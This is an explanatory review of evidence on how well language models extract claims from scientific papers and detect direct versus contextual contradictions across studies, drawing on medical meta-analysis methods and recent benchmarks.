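# How reliably language models detect contradictions across a scientific literature

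## What does it mean for two studies to contradict each other?

Contradiction detection in science is the task of finding claims in different papers that cannot both be true. A claim is one finding from a study, together with its direction, its subject and the conditions under which it holds, such as "in adults over 60, drug A lowers the risk of stroke." Reviewers have long looked for contradictions by hand, and language models now do part of this work. They search for papers, pull out the findings and write a summary, and the quality of the summary depends on how well they handle papers that disagree. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from medicine, where people have spent decades working out rules for conflicting studies.

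*A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* (Alamri and Stevenson, 2016) describes a long dispute over whether aspirin prevents heart attacks. One team found that it did. A second group found little difference in death rates between people who often took aspirin and people who never did, and another study also failed to show protection. The first team then ran a new experiment and again found a benefit. After 20 years of argument, researchers concluded that aspirin reduces the risk of non-fatal heart attacks. Part of the disagreement may have arisen because some results concerned death rates and others concerned heart attack rates.

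### Where contradictions come up in a review

Medicine's usual tool for settling such questions is the systematic review, which finds, selects, appraises and combines studies by rules fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes these reviews, has its authors write the rules in a protocol before they begin. In the *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) report that a full review often takes more than two years after the protocol is published, which partly explains the interest in automation.

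Cochrane's *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022), a set of training slides, lists ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. The five that matter most here are search, screening, extraction, appraisal and synthesis.

Reviewers first search databases for every study that might bear on the question. If the search misses studies, reviewers can overlook a contradiction, because the missing studies are often unpublished ones with unwelcome or uninteresting results. Reviewers then keep only the studies that meet their criteria for population, treatment, comparison and outcome. These criteria determine which studies count as comparable.

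Reviewers extract the numbers from each paper into a common form, and a mistake at this step can create a false contradiction. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) give the example of entering a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation. For a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the software calculates a margin of error ten times too narrow, and trials that agree can appear to contradict each other.

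In appraisal, reviewers judge how far each study's design could have biased its result. If a weak study conflicts with a strong one, the weakness may fully explain the conflict. In synthesis, reviewers then combine the results, often by meta-analysis, which pools them statistically. They must decide whether the remaining disagreement is real and whether an average would be meaningful. Deeks and colleagues warn that it may not be when the studies find effects in opposite directions.

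### Direct contradictions and contextual differences

Two claims directly contradict each other when they concern comparable conditions and cannot both be true. Many apparent conflicts are contextual differences, where the studies differ in population, dose, outcome or method, and both claims may be true.

*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired claims from biomedical abstracts, illustrates the distinction with the antibiotic colistin. Laboratories test whether a bacterium is susceptible to a drug by measuring the lowest concentration that stops it growing and comparing this with a fixed cut-off, the breakpoint. Claim A is that a colistin breakpoint of 2 mg/L correctly identifies susceptible samples of *Acinetobacter baumannii* in Greek intensive care units. Claim B is that the same breakpoint misclassifies 30% of the resistant samples in a Thai surveillance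 study.

Both claims could be true, even though they seem to disagree about whether the breakpoint works. The strains in Greece and Thailand may differ, and so may the way laboratories run the test, so the same cut-off could do well in one place and badly in the other. The claims could also be compatible because claim A is about susceptible bacteria and claim B is about resistant ones, a possibility that Hossain and colleagues do not list. Even in a single hospital, a cut-off could label every susceptible sample correctly and still mislabel three in ten of the resistant ones as susceptible. To contradict claim A directly, someone would need to show that the breakpoint fails on *susceptible* samples, with the same strains and the same laboratory method.

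"Cannot both be true" is a demanding standard for scientific prose, because researchers hedge and two hedged sentences are rarely inconsistent in strict logic. Alamri and Stevenson therefore count two texts as contradictory when what they imply about a given fact is *unlikely* to be true at the same time. Under this test, the same two texts can agree or conflict depending on which fact is considered. For example, one abstract in their collection reports no major role for fish in preventing heart failure. Another reports that tuna and other baked or broiled fish, but not fried fish, are associated with less heart failure in older adults. The two abstracts agree that fried fish does not prevent heart failure but conflict on whether tuna protects older adults. Alamri and Stevenson also judged the sentences without their surrounding context, to keep the problem manageable, so some of the conflicts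 in their collection may be due to differences in context.

Studies with conflicting numbers may also have abstracts that don't contradict each other. Alamri and Stevenson picked 40 reviews of heart disease because their forest plots, which chart each study's estimate and margin of error, suggested that the studies disagreed. Two annotators with medical training then marked whether the main claim in each abstract answered the review's question with a yes or a no. They found no contradiction in 16 of the 40 reviews. A study's estimate can fall on the other side of the no-effect line by an insignificant margin, and the abstract may not mention it.

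### "Significant" against "not significant"

A false contradiction can arise when one study's result is statistically significant and another's is not. By convention, a result is significant if, supposing the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. Some people, including researchers, misread a significant result as "it works" and a non-significant one as "it doesn't". *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) describes a team who studied anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of heart rhythm. The team found 20% more risk in patients who took the drugs. Because the result was not significant, they concluded that the drugs were "not associated" with the condition and that their finding contrasted with an earlier, significant one.

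Suppose two trials test the same drug and report a risk ratio, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group, so 1 means no effect. The ratio is 0.80 in the first trial, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.97, and 0.90 in the second, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.09. The first result is statistically significant because its interval excludes 1, while the second is not because its interval includes 1. Someone who summarised the trials only by whether they were significant would report that they disagree.

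The right comparison is between the two studies' estimates. In *Interaction revisited*, Altman and Bland (2003) discuss the general method of dividing the difference between the estimates by its standard error. For ratios, the calculation is done on the logarithmic scale.

1. The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223 and that of 0.90 is −0.105. The difference is 0.118.
2. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is the log of the upper limit minus the log of the lower limit, divided by 3.92. That gives 0.098 for the first trial and 0.099 for the second.
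3. The standard error of the difference is √(0.098² + 0.099²), or 0.139.
4. Dividing 0.118 by 0.139 gives about 0.85.

A value above 1.96 would be significant at the usual level. The value here is 0.85, and if the drug's true effect were the same in both trials, their results would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time, so the trials are compatible. Pooling them gives an interval from 0.74 to 0.97, which is stronger evidence for the drug than the second trial alone.

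Compatible results can still reflect different effects, though. On the same figures, the second risk ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.48 times the first. To clearly contradict the first trial, the second would need a risk ratio closer to 1.25, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.52. The gap would then be 3.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in about one in 700 comparisons.

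Deeks and colleagues likewise warn that when one subgroup in a review shows a significant effect and another does not, the second may simply contain less information. Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap is not enough either, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is significant.

### Heterogeneity

With a dozen trials, comparing pairs becomes hard to manage, and reviewers want one measure of how much the whole set disagrees. They call variation among studies heterogeneity. It can be clinical (different patients or treatments), methodological (different designs or ways of measuring) or statistical, meaning the results differ by more than expected by chance.

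The usual starting point is a statistic called Q. It adds up the squared distances between each study's result and the pooled result, with more weight on the more precise studies. If only chance were at work, Q would come out on average at the number of studies minus one, its "degrees of freedom" (df). HealthKnowledge, a public-health teaching site, gives the formula for the related measure I-squared:

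I² = (Q − df) / Q × 100%

I-squared estimates the share of the variation that comes from something other than chance. If the formula gives a negative value, reviewers set it to zero. For the two compatible trials, Q is 0.85 squared, or about 0.7, which is less than the one degree of freedom, so I-squared is 0%. For the clashing pair (0.80 and 1.25), Q is about 10.2 and I-squared is 90%.

Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide to interpreting I-squared, in overlapping bands. Heterogeneity might not matter up to 40%, may be moderate from 30% to 60%, may be substantial from 50% to 90%, and is considerable from 75% upwards. They caution against relying on these thresholds because I-squared is very uncertain when there are few studies. A high I-squared also doesn't show what caused the heterogeneity, which could be a direct contradiction, a difference in dose or a mistyped standard error.

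### How often later research contradicts a finding

The best-known count of contradicted findings is in Ioannidis (2005), *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*. He took 45 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times and each claiming that a treatment worked, and looked for other research that was of comparable size or better controlled. That research contradicted 7 of the claims (16%). For another 7, it found that the benefit was at most half as large, short-lived, or limited in its application. It confirmed 20 (44%). The remaining 11 had not been properly tested, so 14 of the 34 tested claims did not fully hold up.

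Later studies contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Ioannidis sorted the studies by their authors' final conclusion, "effective" or "ineffective", so the significance mistake described above could have affected some of the classifications.

In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) found 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations. Only 24 had a replication that matched on patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Of those, 20 (83%) replicated, meaning that the confidence intervals overlapped and, if the original effect was significant, the replication found a significant effect in the same direction. The equivalent figure for Ioannidis's earlier sample is 59%. It is not clear that medicine improved between the two samples, because the rate was 87% in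 both when da Costa and colleagues restricted Ioannidis's sample to interventional studies and counted significance alone.

Two of their four failures also show that whether a study counts as "contradicted" depends on the test and the outcome used. A large European trial of prostate cancer screening found a rate ratio for prostate cancer death of 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98), and the later meta-analysis found 0.96 (0.85 to 1.08). The intervals overlap, and the trial was counted as a failure only because the second result was not significant. In a lung cancer trial of the drug pembrolizumab, the ratio for disease progression was 0.50, but in the follow-up trial it was 1.07. da Costa and colleagues call this a statistical accident, which is hard to accept because the gap is about 4.5 standard errors by the test above. The patients or the conduct of the trials probably differed. Yet both trials showed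 a benefit for overall survival, so they do not contradict each other on that outcome.

Da Costa and colleagues cite two other counts, in which the contradicted share was 19% for highly cited psychiatry papers and 22% for critical care. All of these figures are close to one in five or one in six, but the denominators differ and every sample consists of prominent papers.

### Scoring a contradiction detector

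Testing a model requires a task with right answers, and researchers often use natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. None of these three labels means that both sentences are true in different places, and according to Hossain and colleagues, a standard system of this kind would call the colistin pair a contradiction.

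Scoring the answers requires a few measures, which are easiest to understand with invented counts. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pairs of claims, of which 50 are contradictions.

| | Contradiction | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the pair | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that have the problem, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of items with the problem that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Here it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The false-positive rate is the share of items without the problem that the model flags, here 40 of 950, or about 4%.

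Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 95% in this example, but a program that flagged nothing would also score 95%. Similarly, on one version of BioDivergence, a real test, always answering "no conflict" gives 71% accuracy and an F1 of zero on contradictions.

Precision also depends on how rare contradictions are. If the model in the table kept the same recall and false-positive rate but only 5 pairs in 1,000 were contradictions, it would find 4 of them and wrongly flag about 42 other pairs. Its precision would drop from 50% to about 9%, and a person checking its output would go through eleven or twelve flags for each real contradiction.

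## How reliably do models read a single paper?

A model has to read two studies correctly before it can compare them. If it drops a condition from a finding or copies a number from the wrong column, it compares claims that aren't in the studies.

### From a paper to a list of claims

Claim extraction turns a paper's text, tables and figures into separate claims or data items. Reviewers write a form listing the data they need, such as the number of patients, the dose, the outcome and the size of the effect. Software converts the PDF into plain text, or into page images if the model can read them, and the model fills in the form. A good form also includes a field for the passage that supports each answer, so that a person can check it.

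An invented trial illustrates where errors can occur in reading a paper. Researchers give drug A to 100 adults and a placebo to another 100, then count strokes over two years. They find 12 strokes with the drug and 15 without it, a risk ratio of 0.80 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.62, so the trial doesn't establish whether the drug works. Among the 80 patients over 75 (40 in each group), they find 2 strokes with the drug and 10 without it, a risk ratio of 0.20 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.86. They write in the abstract that drug A prevents strokes in older patients.

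A model could record "drug A lowers the risk of stroke, risk ratio 0.20" and leave out the age limit. A second trial that found no effect in adults of all ages would then look like a contradiction, although the first trial's own result for all adults was also inconclusive. Converting a PDF to text can run a table's columns together, and if the 12 and the 15 change places, the ratio becomes 1.25 and the drug seems to cause strokes. A model might also mistake a two-year risk for a yearly one. Some numbers appear only in a figure, so a model that reads only the text will miss them.

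An abstract can mislead a model because it includes the authors' interpretation of the results. Researchers call it "spin" when a report makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for instance by leading with a favourable subgroup when the treatment has failed on the main outcome. One way to test whether spin affects a model is to give it different sections of the same report and see whether its verdict changes. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) does this with 250 cancer trials, asking GPT models whether each trial met its primary endpoint, the main outcome its authors had chosen in advance.

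### Accuracy on routine items

People make these mistakes too, in roughly 15% of the items they extract, so systematic reviews often use two people. *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction in systematic reviews* (Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues, 2006) found that having one person extract and a second check produced about a fifth more errors than having two people extract independently. A model that gets one item in ten wrong could therefore acceptably replace one of the two readers, provided the other catches its mistakes.

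Some models had reached about that level by early 2025, at least on simple items. *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models for Extraction of CONSORT* tested three chatbots on completing the CONSORT checklist, which sets out what the report of a randomised trial should contain. Gemini and Claude were accurate in over 90% of cases, but ChatGPT was not. A reader's comment on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, says that an AI judging research practices was about as accurate as a single human reviewer, at around 86%. That evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the human error rate of about 15%.

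However, a model can average 90% and still have a large weakness. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He and Bian, 2025) separated the checklist items that trial reports had covered properly from those they had not. The models' F1 was above 0.85 on the properly covered items but rarely rose above 0.40 on the others.

The gap makes sense because a model can confirm that a paper describes its randomisation by finding one passage, but to establish that the description is missing, it has to rule out every passage, including those that sound like a description but leave out the method. Omissions also matter when studies disagree. A trial that never mentions blinding may have found a benefit only because patients or doctors knew who was getting the drug.

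Linking a claim to its evidence is harder than filling in a checklist, because the claim may be in the abstract and the evidence spread over two tables and an appendix. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, which tested six models on more than 300 pairs of claims and evidence. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude, did better than open ones. All the models improved when they worked in several passes or took the claims one at a time, though this took more computing.

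### Seven experts and four models

The most detailed comparison of models with specialists used papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people, on which the evidence conflicts. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 24 of these papers and wrote a 77-question form covering the sample, the methods, the strength of the evidence and ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. They recruited seven experts and assigned three to each paper. In November 2025 they gave the same form and papers to four models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller, cheaper versions, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

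Experts often disagree about such questions, so there was no single answer key. Kokkas and colleagues measured how much the experts agreed with one another, then added a model's answers as if it were another expert. They counted the model as expert-level if agreement held steady or rose. Both GPT models passed, but both Gemini models lowered the agreement. The test used only 24 papers and could easily miss a modest difference, so passing it doesn't prove that the GPT models are as good as experts.

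The Gemini models failed mainly because they were too lenient. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, which can at most hint at a cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it met eight of the ten criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that it met all ten, including evidence that preventing the infection prevents the cancer. Experts typically found that papers met between zero and four. This error is damaging in a search for contradictions because a model that records a loose correlation as proof of causation will then report a contradiction with every careful study that found no effect.

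The models rarely invented claims. Kokkas and colleagues checked 75 free-text answers from each model by hand and found two fabricated or distorted statements from Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven from GPT-5 Nano and none from the two large models. Most errors were misreadings of laboratory methods. In one case, GPT-5 Nano wrongly described a study as lacking proper controls and rated its evidence lower as a result.

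Omissions were far more common. Depending on the model, 64 to 68 of the 75 answers left out something that at least one expert had included. Most of these gaps were minor, and the models also added many correct points that the experts had left out. The gaps were more serious on questions about methods, where the models often failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors. The models' free-text answers were also more alike than the experts' were, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence that both are right than it might seem.

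### Contradictions inside one paper

The form also asked whether each paper contradicted itself, for example by giving two different sample sizes. One researcher, a clinician-scientist in training, had found 13 such contradictions and discussed them with the team. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, and they found just one. Gemini 2.5 Pro found three real contradictions that the researcher had missed, and GPT-5 found five. Three models also reported false contradictions: Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one, GPT-5 two and GPT-5 Nano four.

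The human was therefore an imperfect standard. GPT-5 found six real contradictions and the human found 13, but only one was found by both. If the two searches were independent, the human caught about one in six of the contradictions, which would put the true total near 80. That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single shared finding, but both probably missed many contradictions.

When Kokkas and colleagues gave the models only the passages, tables or figures containing the 13 contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. (Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical limits.) They attribute the earlier failure to limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but they had picked models whose windows could hold the form and the paper together, so lack of room is an unlikely cause. Models can do worse as their input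 gets longer, even when all of it fits. The contradiction question was also one of 77 that the model had to answer together. Finding the relevant parts of the paper may have been most of the difficulty, and the short excerpts removed that step.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, tested that last possibility directly. They took 31 complete manuscripts in which peer reviewers had spotted a figure or table that conflicted with the text. In one, the caption describes a component as taking text input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the papers without any hint that something was wrong. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 47 (3.3%) correctly described the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of those 47.

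The reviews mentioned the flawed figures only slightly more often than sound ones nearby (58% vs. 54%), so a fluent discussion of a figure provides almost no evidence that the model compared it with the text.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, with 186 reviews for each version.

| What the model received | Reviews that described the conflict |
|---|---|
| The paper and a neutral request to review it | 4.3% |
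| An added instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The name of the flawed figure, without a warning | 20.4% |
| Both the instruction and the name | 17.2% |
| A shortlist of figures chosen by the model | 4.8% |

Only naming the figure made a clear difference. The difference between 4.3% and 7.0% could be due to chance, so users can't expect much from adding "check for inconsistencies" to a prompt. For the shortlist, the model picked the figures most central to the paper's claims and checked the top three, but the flawed figure was among them in only 34% of runs. A model might do better if it ranked figures by how likely they were to be wrong, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

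Even when the figure was named, four out of five reviews missed the conflict. That is much worse than GPT-5's result on short excerpts, where it found 12 of 13 contradictions. The tasks differed, though. GPT-5 had nothing else to read and was looking for a contradiction, whereas the models in the figure study had the whole paper to read and a general review to write. For 14 of the manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues supplied a cropped image of the figure next to the conflicting sentence, and still only 15.5% of reviews described the conflict. Most of the near misses criticised something else.

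The absolute rates are probably too high. A pair of models graded the reviews, and when two of the researchers audited a sample, they could decide on 19 of the accepted reviews and both confirmed only 10 of them. Models newer than these six were also available by the time the study appeared in November 2026.

### Catching errors and raising false alarms

A model that could spot flawed studies would settle some contradictions, but in 2025 models mostly could not do this. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, by Son, Hong and colleagues, introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 published papers with 91 errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, meaning that about one in 16 of its flags matched a known error. Some of the other flags may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

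By late 2026, models scored far higher on another test. It extends a 2008 experiment in which 607 peer reviewers read three reports of clinical trials, unaware that the researchers had planted errors in them, such as faulty randomisation. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. According to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N + 1, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the same task to 15 models. The weakest found 53% of the errors, and GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

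The 2008 papers might have been in the models' training data, so Rust's team added randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% in the main test and up to 99% on the newer papers, according to Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish news report, so memory of the old papers doesn't explain the result. The models may still have learned which types of error to expect, since the 14 types had been in print for years.

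Recall on planted errors doesn't tell an editor how often a model reports errors that aren't there. The judges, two other AI models, compared each review with a fixed list of errors, so a review that complains about everything would score well. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found that models can report errors in most articles. He gave three open models about 34,000 articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its methods, telling them to leave out anything they were unsure of. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B said yes for between 58% and 95% of the articles they gave a usable answer on, depending on the journal. Gemma 3 said yes for 97% or more in every journal.

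Some of those articles surely have errors. But when Thelwall checked 30 of them by hand, he found only two with plausible allegations, both too complicated for him to be certain about. The other allegations were wrong or concerned slips such as a missing decimal point. If 100 papers in 1,000 have a serious flaw, and a model flags 96 of them along with 90% of the sound ones, it will flag 906 papers in total. About 11% of those will be flawed, compared with 10% of all 1,000 papers.

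Thelwall's models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so Claude Opus 5.5 may raise fewer false alarms. But *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found a similar problem with four models that were current in October. Hamroun had them review 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one field-specific flaw in each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

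These detection rates are well below those from Rust's team. The gap may partly reflect the papers tested, since trial reports follow a standard structure and have familiar flaws, while Hamroun's articles covered general science, life science and clinical medicine, each with a different flaw. The choice of models may also explain some of it, as two of Hamroun's four were open. The harsh verdicts are harder to interpret. Leading journals reject most submissions, so some severity could be reasonable in a model asked to review for them, but that would not make the reviews more useful for telling sound papers from flawed ones.

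Models without web access also mostly miss retractions, even though a journal's retraction notice is a much simpler signal that something is wrong with a paper. Thelwall asked the same three models about 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, months before the models' training data ended. They recognised between 12% and 18% of them as retracted, and often gave the wrong reason when they did. For a famous retracted paper on superconductivity, Gemma 3 cited "data fabrication", whereas the reason stated in the notice was that the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing. False claims of retraction were rare, at about one in 900 answers on full articles. A model working offline may therefore treat a retracted finding as valid evidence and report a contradiction with the studies that refuted it. Checking the paper's status online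 would prevent this.

### When the choice of model changes the result

Of Hamroun's four models, one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. A difference that large is easy to notice, but two models with nearly the same accuracy can also disagree, and then a researcher has little reason to suspect that the choice of model matters.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Even among models that answered more than 60% correctly, pairs gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions.

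To show why this matters for research, Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new antibiotic. An annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether the patient had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect in the simulation is 1.0 in log odds, a scale statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Pattern of errors | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
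|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | Random | 0.62 |
| 2 | 93.6% | Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in the others | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93.8% | Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in the others | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. With these settings, about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients actually have a reaction, a gap of 20 percentage points. Annotator 2 misses a quarter of the reactions in the treated group, so it reports 37.5% against roughly 30%, and the gap shrinks to about 8 points. Annotator 3 misses reactions in the untreated group, which makes the drug look more dangerous than it is. Random errors also distort the estimate, but only by pulling it towards zero.

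The same problem appeared in milder form in real data. In a trial of a reading programme in 30 American primary schools, researchers had estimated an effect of 0.44 from human graders' scores of the pupils' essays. Yang and Wang had eight models score the same essays. All eight sets of scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. GPT-OSS 120B matched the human scores most closely but still gave a fairly modest effect, so agreement with the human graders was a poor guide to which estimate to trust.

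In their second example, the choice of model changed the direction of the result. An earlier study had found that Russian state television tends to credit the country's officials with good economic news. Some models' classifications of the news reports reproduced this finding, while others gave the opposite result, with officials more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Models should disagree less when they copy a risk ratio from a table than when they score an essay or decide who gets the credit in a news report, which takes judgement. But extraction for a review also involves judgements, such as whether an abstract supports a treatment or how far a study's design could have biased its results. If a team switches models halfway through a review, papers read before the switch could seem to disagree with those read after it, even if their findings are the same.

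## Can models tell a real contradiction from a difference in conditions?

Once a model has correctly extracted a claim from each of two papers, it has to determine whether the claims conflict and, if they do, whether a difference in patients, dose or method could explain the conflict. Researchers have tested software on the first task for about a decade, but most tests of the second are recent.

### Early tests and a score of 97%

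ManConCorpus, which Alamri and Stevenson published in 2016, has become a popular test set. It has 259 heart-disease abstracts and 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspirin causes bleeding in patients having coronary bypass surgery. Annotators marked whether each abstract answered its question yes or no, and found 180 yeses and 79 noes. Any two abstracts that answer the same question differently form a potential contradiction.

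Kahanda (2025) reported that PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, reached an F1 of 97% on pairs of sentences from this collection. The report appeared in the abstracts of the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, a conference on medical computing. Kahanda called the result preliminary and said the approach needed testing on other topics.

Such a score is easier to reach on a small collection with repeated topics. The average question has about 11 abstracts, which gives 55 pairs, and each claim appears in 10 of them. If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the pairs for testing, each claim in a test pair also appears in nine other pairs, about seven of them in the training set. A model can infer from those seven labels whether the claim is a yes or a no, and if it does this for both claims, it can label the pair without comparing them. Kahanda does not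 describe how the pairs were divided, so this may not have happened. Putting all the pairs for each question in the same set would prevent it, but a test set of a fifth of the collection would then cover only five questions, too few to show how well a model would do on a new topic.

The labels also ignore conditions. When a sentence contained more than one finding, the annotators chose the one that best fitted the question, usually the more general one. For example, one study linked baked or broiled fish to less heart failure in postmenopausal women, and fried fish to more. The annotators recorded only the finding about baked fish and labeled the study "yes". A model that learned these labels perfectly would learn to ignore how the fish was cooked and who ate it.

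Later researchers widened the range of examples. *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature* (Sosa et al., 2022) uses pairs of claims about drugs such as hydroxychloroquine, labeled by experts for natural language inference. *Clinical Contradiction Detection* (Makhervaks, Gillis and Radinsky, 2023) uses training pairs generated automatically from 22 million abstracts with the help of a structured list of medical terms.

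Some systems still compare little more than the direction of the findings. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a tool that summarises research for clinicians. It flags two claims as contradictory if one is labelled "increases" and the other "decreases" or "no effect", provided that their wording is similar enough to suggest the same topic. The similarity score has to fall between 0.5 and 0.8, because SCEPTER treats anything above 0.8 as a duplicate even when the labels differ. SCEPTER might therefore discard the clearest direct contradictions as repeats. For example, if two trials tested the same dose in the same kind of patient and only one found a benefit, their claims could still have almost identical wording. Counting "increases" and "no effect" as a contradiction can also mistakenly treat a significant and a non-significant result as opposites.

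### Asking what would happen if the trials matched

*Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale* (Lan, Menke and colleagues, 2026) introduced DrugCon in November, a system designed to find and explain conflicts among the abstracts of randomised trials. For example, one trial might find that adults taking 20 mg of drug A a day had fewer days with migraine than on placebo, while another might find that teenagers taking 10 mg had no fewer severe attacks.

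1. DrugCon extracts each trial's conclusion: drug A prevents migraine, and drug A does not prevent migraine.
2. It links the two conclusions because they concern the same drug and the same disease. It would not link either one to a trial of drug A for epilepsy.
3. It tests whether the linked conclusions contradict each other, using counterfactual reasoning.
4. It explains the conflict by choosing from ten factors on which studies can differ. Here it should pick population, dosage and outcome measure.

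Counterfactual reasoning means supposing that something were different and working out what would follow. For the migraine trials, a model could assume that drug A does prevent migraine and judge whether the teenagers' result would then be surprising. If so, the conclusions conflict. It could also assume that the teenagers had taken 20 mg. If it predicts that they would then have benefited, dose is a possible explanation. Otherwise, it should consider other differences, perhaps the patients' age. But nobody ran the trial with the higher dose, so the model's prediction depends on the information it already has about the drug, which may be very little if the drug is new.

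Hossain and colleagues tested this skill separately as part of BioDivergence, the benchmark that supplied the colistin example. They gave models instructions such as "Assume both claims studied the same cohort" and checked whether the models' explanations changed accordingly. Mistral-7B got 74% of 871 cases right and Qwen3-8B got 67%, though both are small models. A fixed template got 52%, so about half the cases can be answered correctly without reasoning.

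Lan and colleagues ran DrugCon on 224,756 abstracts and used the output to build a test set of 542 contradictory pairs from 819 abstracts. DrugCon detected contradictions in this set with an F1 of 0.744, better than rule-based systems, trained classifiers and natural language inference models. If its precision and recall were equal, DrugCon would have found about 403 of the 542 pairs and wrongly flagged about 139 others. Its recall across the literature may be lower than on the test set, which may be missing conflicts that DrugCon failed to extract or link.

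"Contradictory" has a broad meaning here. In 75.5% of the pairs, the trials differed on more than one of the ten factors. They used different outcome measures in 64.0% of pairs, had different populations in 51.3%, and differed in dosage or length of treatment in 35.6%. Many of the apparent contradictions are probably contextual differences. The F1 of 0.744 therefore measures how well DrugCon finds trials that seem to disagree about a drug, but gives little evidence of whether it can identify direct contradictions.

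DrugCon did worse at explaining the conflicts, with an F1 of 0.482. A program that ignored the abstracts and always gave outcome measures, population and dosage as the reasons might score higher. On average, about 1.5 of its three answers would be right, for a precision of 50%. If the average pair had 2.5 factors, its recall would be 60% and its F1 about 0.55. The 2.5 is an assumption. The program would also score lower if Lan and colleagues scored each factor separately and averaged the results, since it never names the other seven. Still, the score alone is no evidence that DrugCon can identify why two particular trials disagree.

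Telling whether two trials differ requires medical knowledge. One might report "depression" and the other "GDS scores", which look like different outcomes. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the open model OLMo correctly matched the two, and its output described the GDS as a scale for measuring depression in older people. In another example, OLMo identified that "pain" does not cover a planned outcome of "pain severity and knee range of motion".

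Even a correctly identified difference may not be the cause of the conflict. Almost any two trials differ in their patients, and most of those differences have no effect on the result, so the factor a model names is only a hypothesis. Testing whether dose explained the migraine results would require a trial that compared the doses, or enough trials at each dose to see a pattern.

### Six kinds of conflict and 13 explanations

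BioDivergence is designed to separate direct contradictions from contextual ones. Hossain and colleagues extracted 527,907 claims from abstracts in five fields, including cancer and infectious disease, and looked for pairs with similar topics and signs of disagreement. They then sorted 12,500 pairs into six classes.

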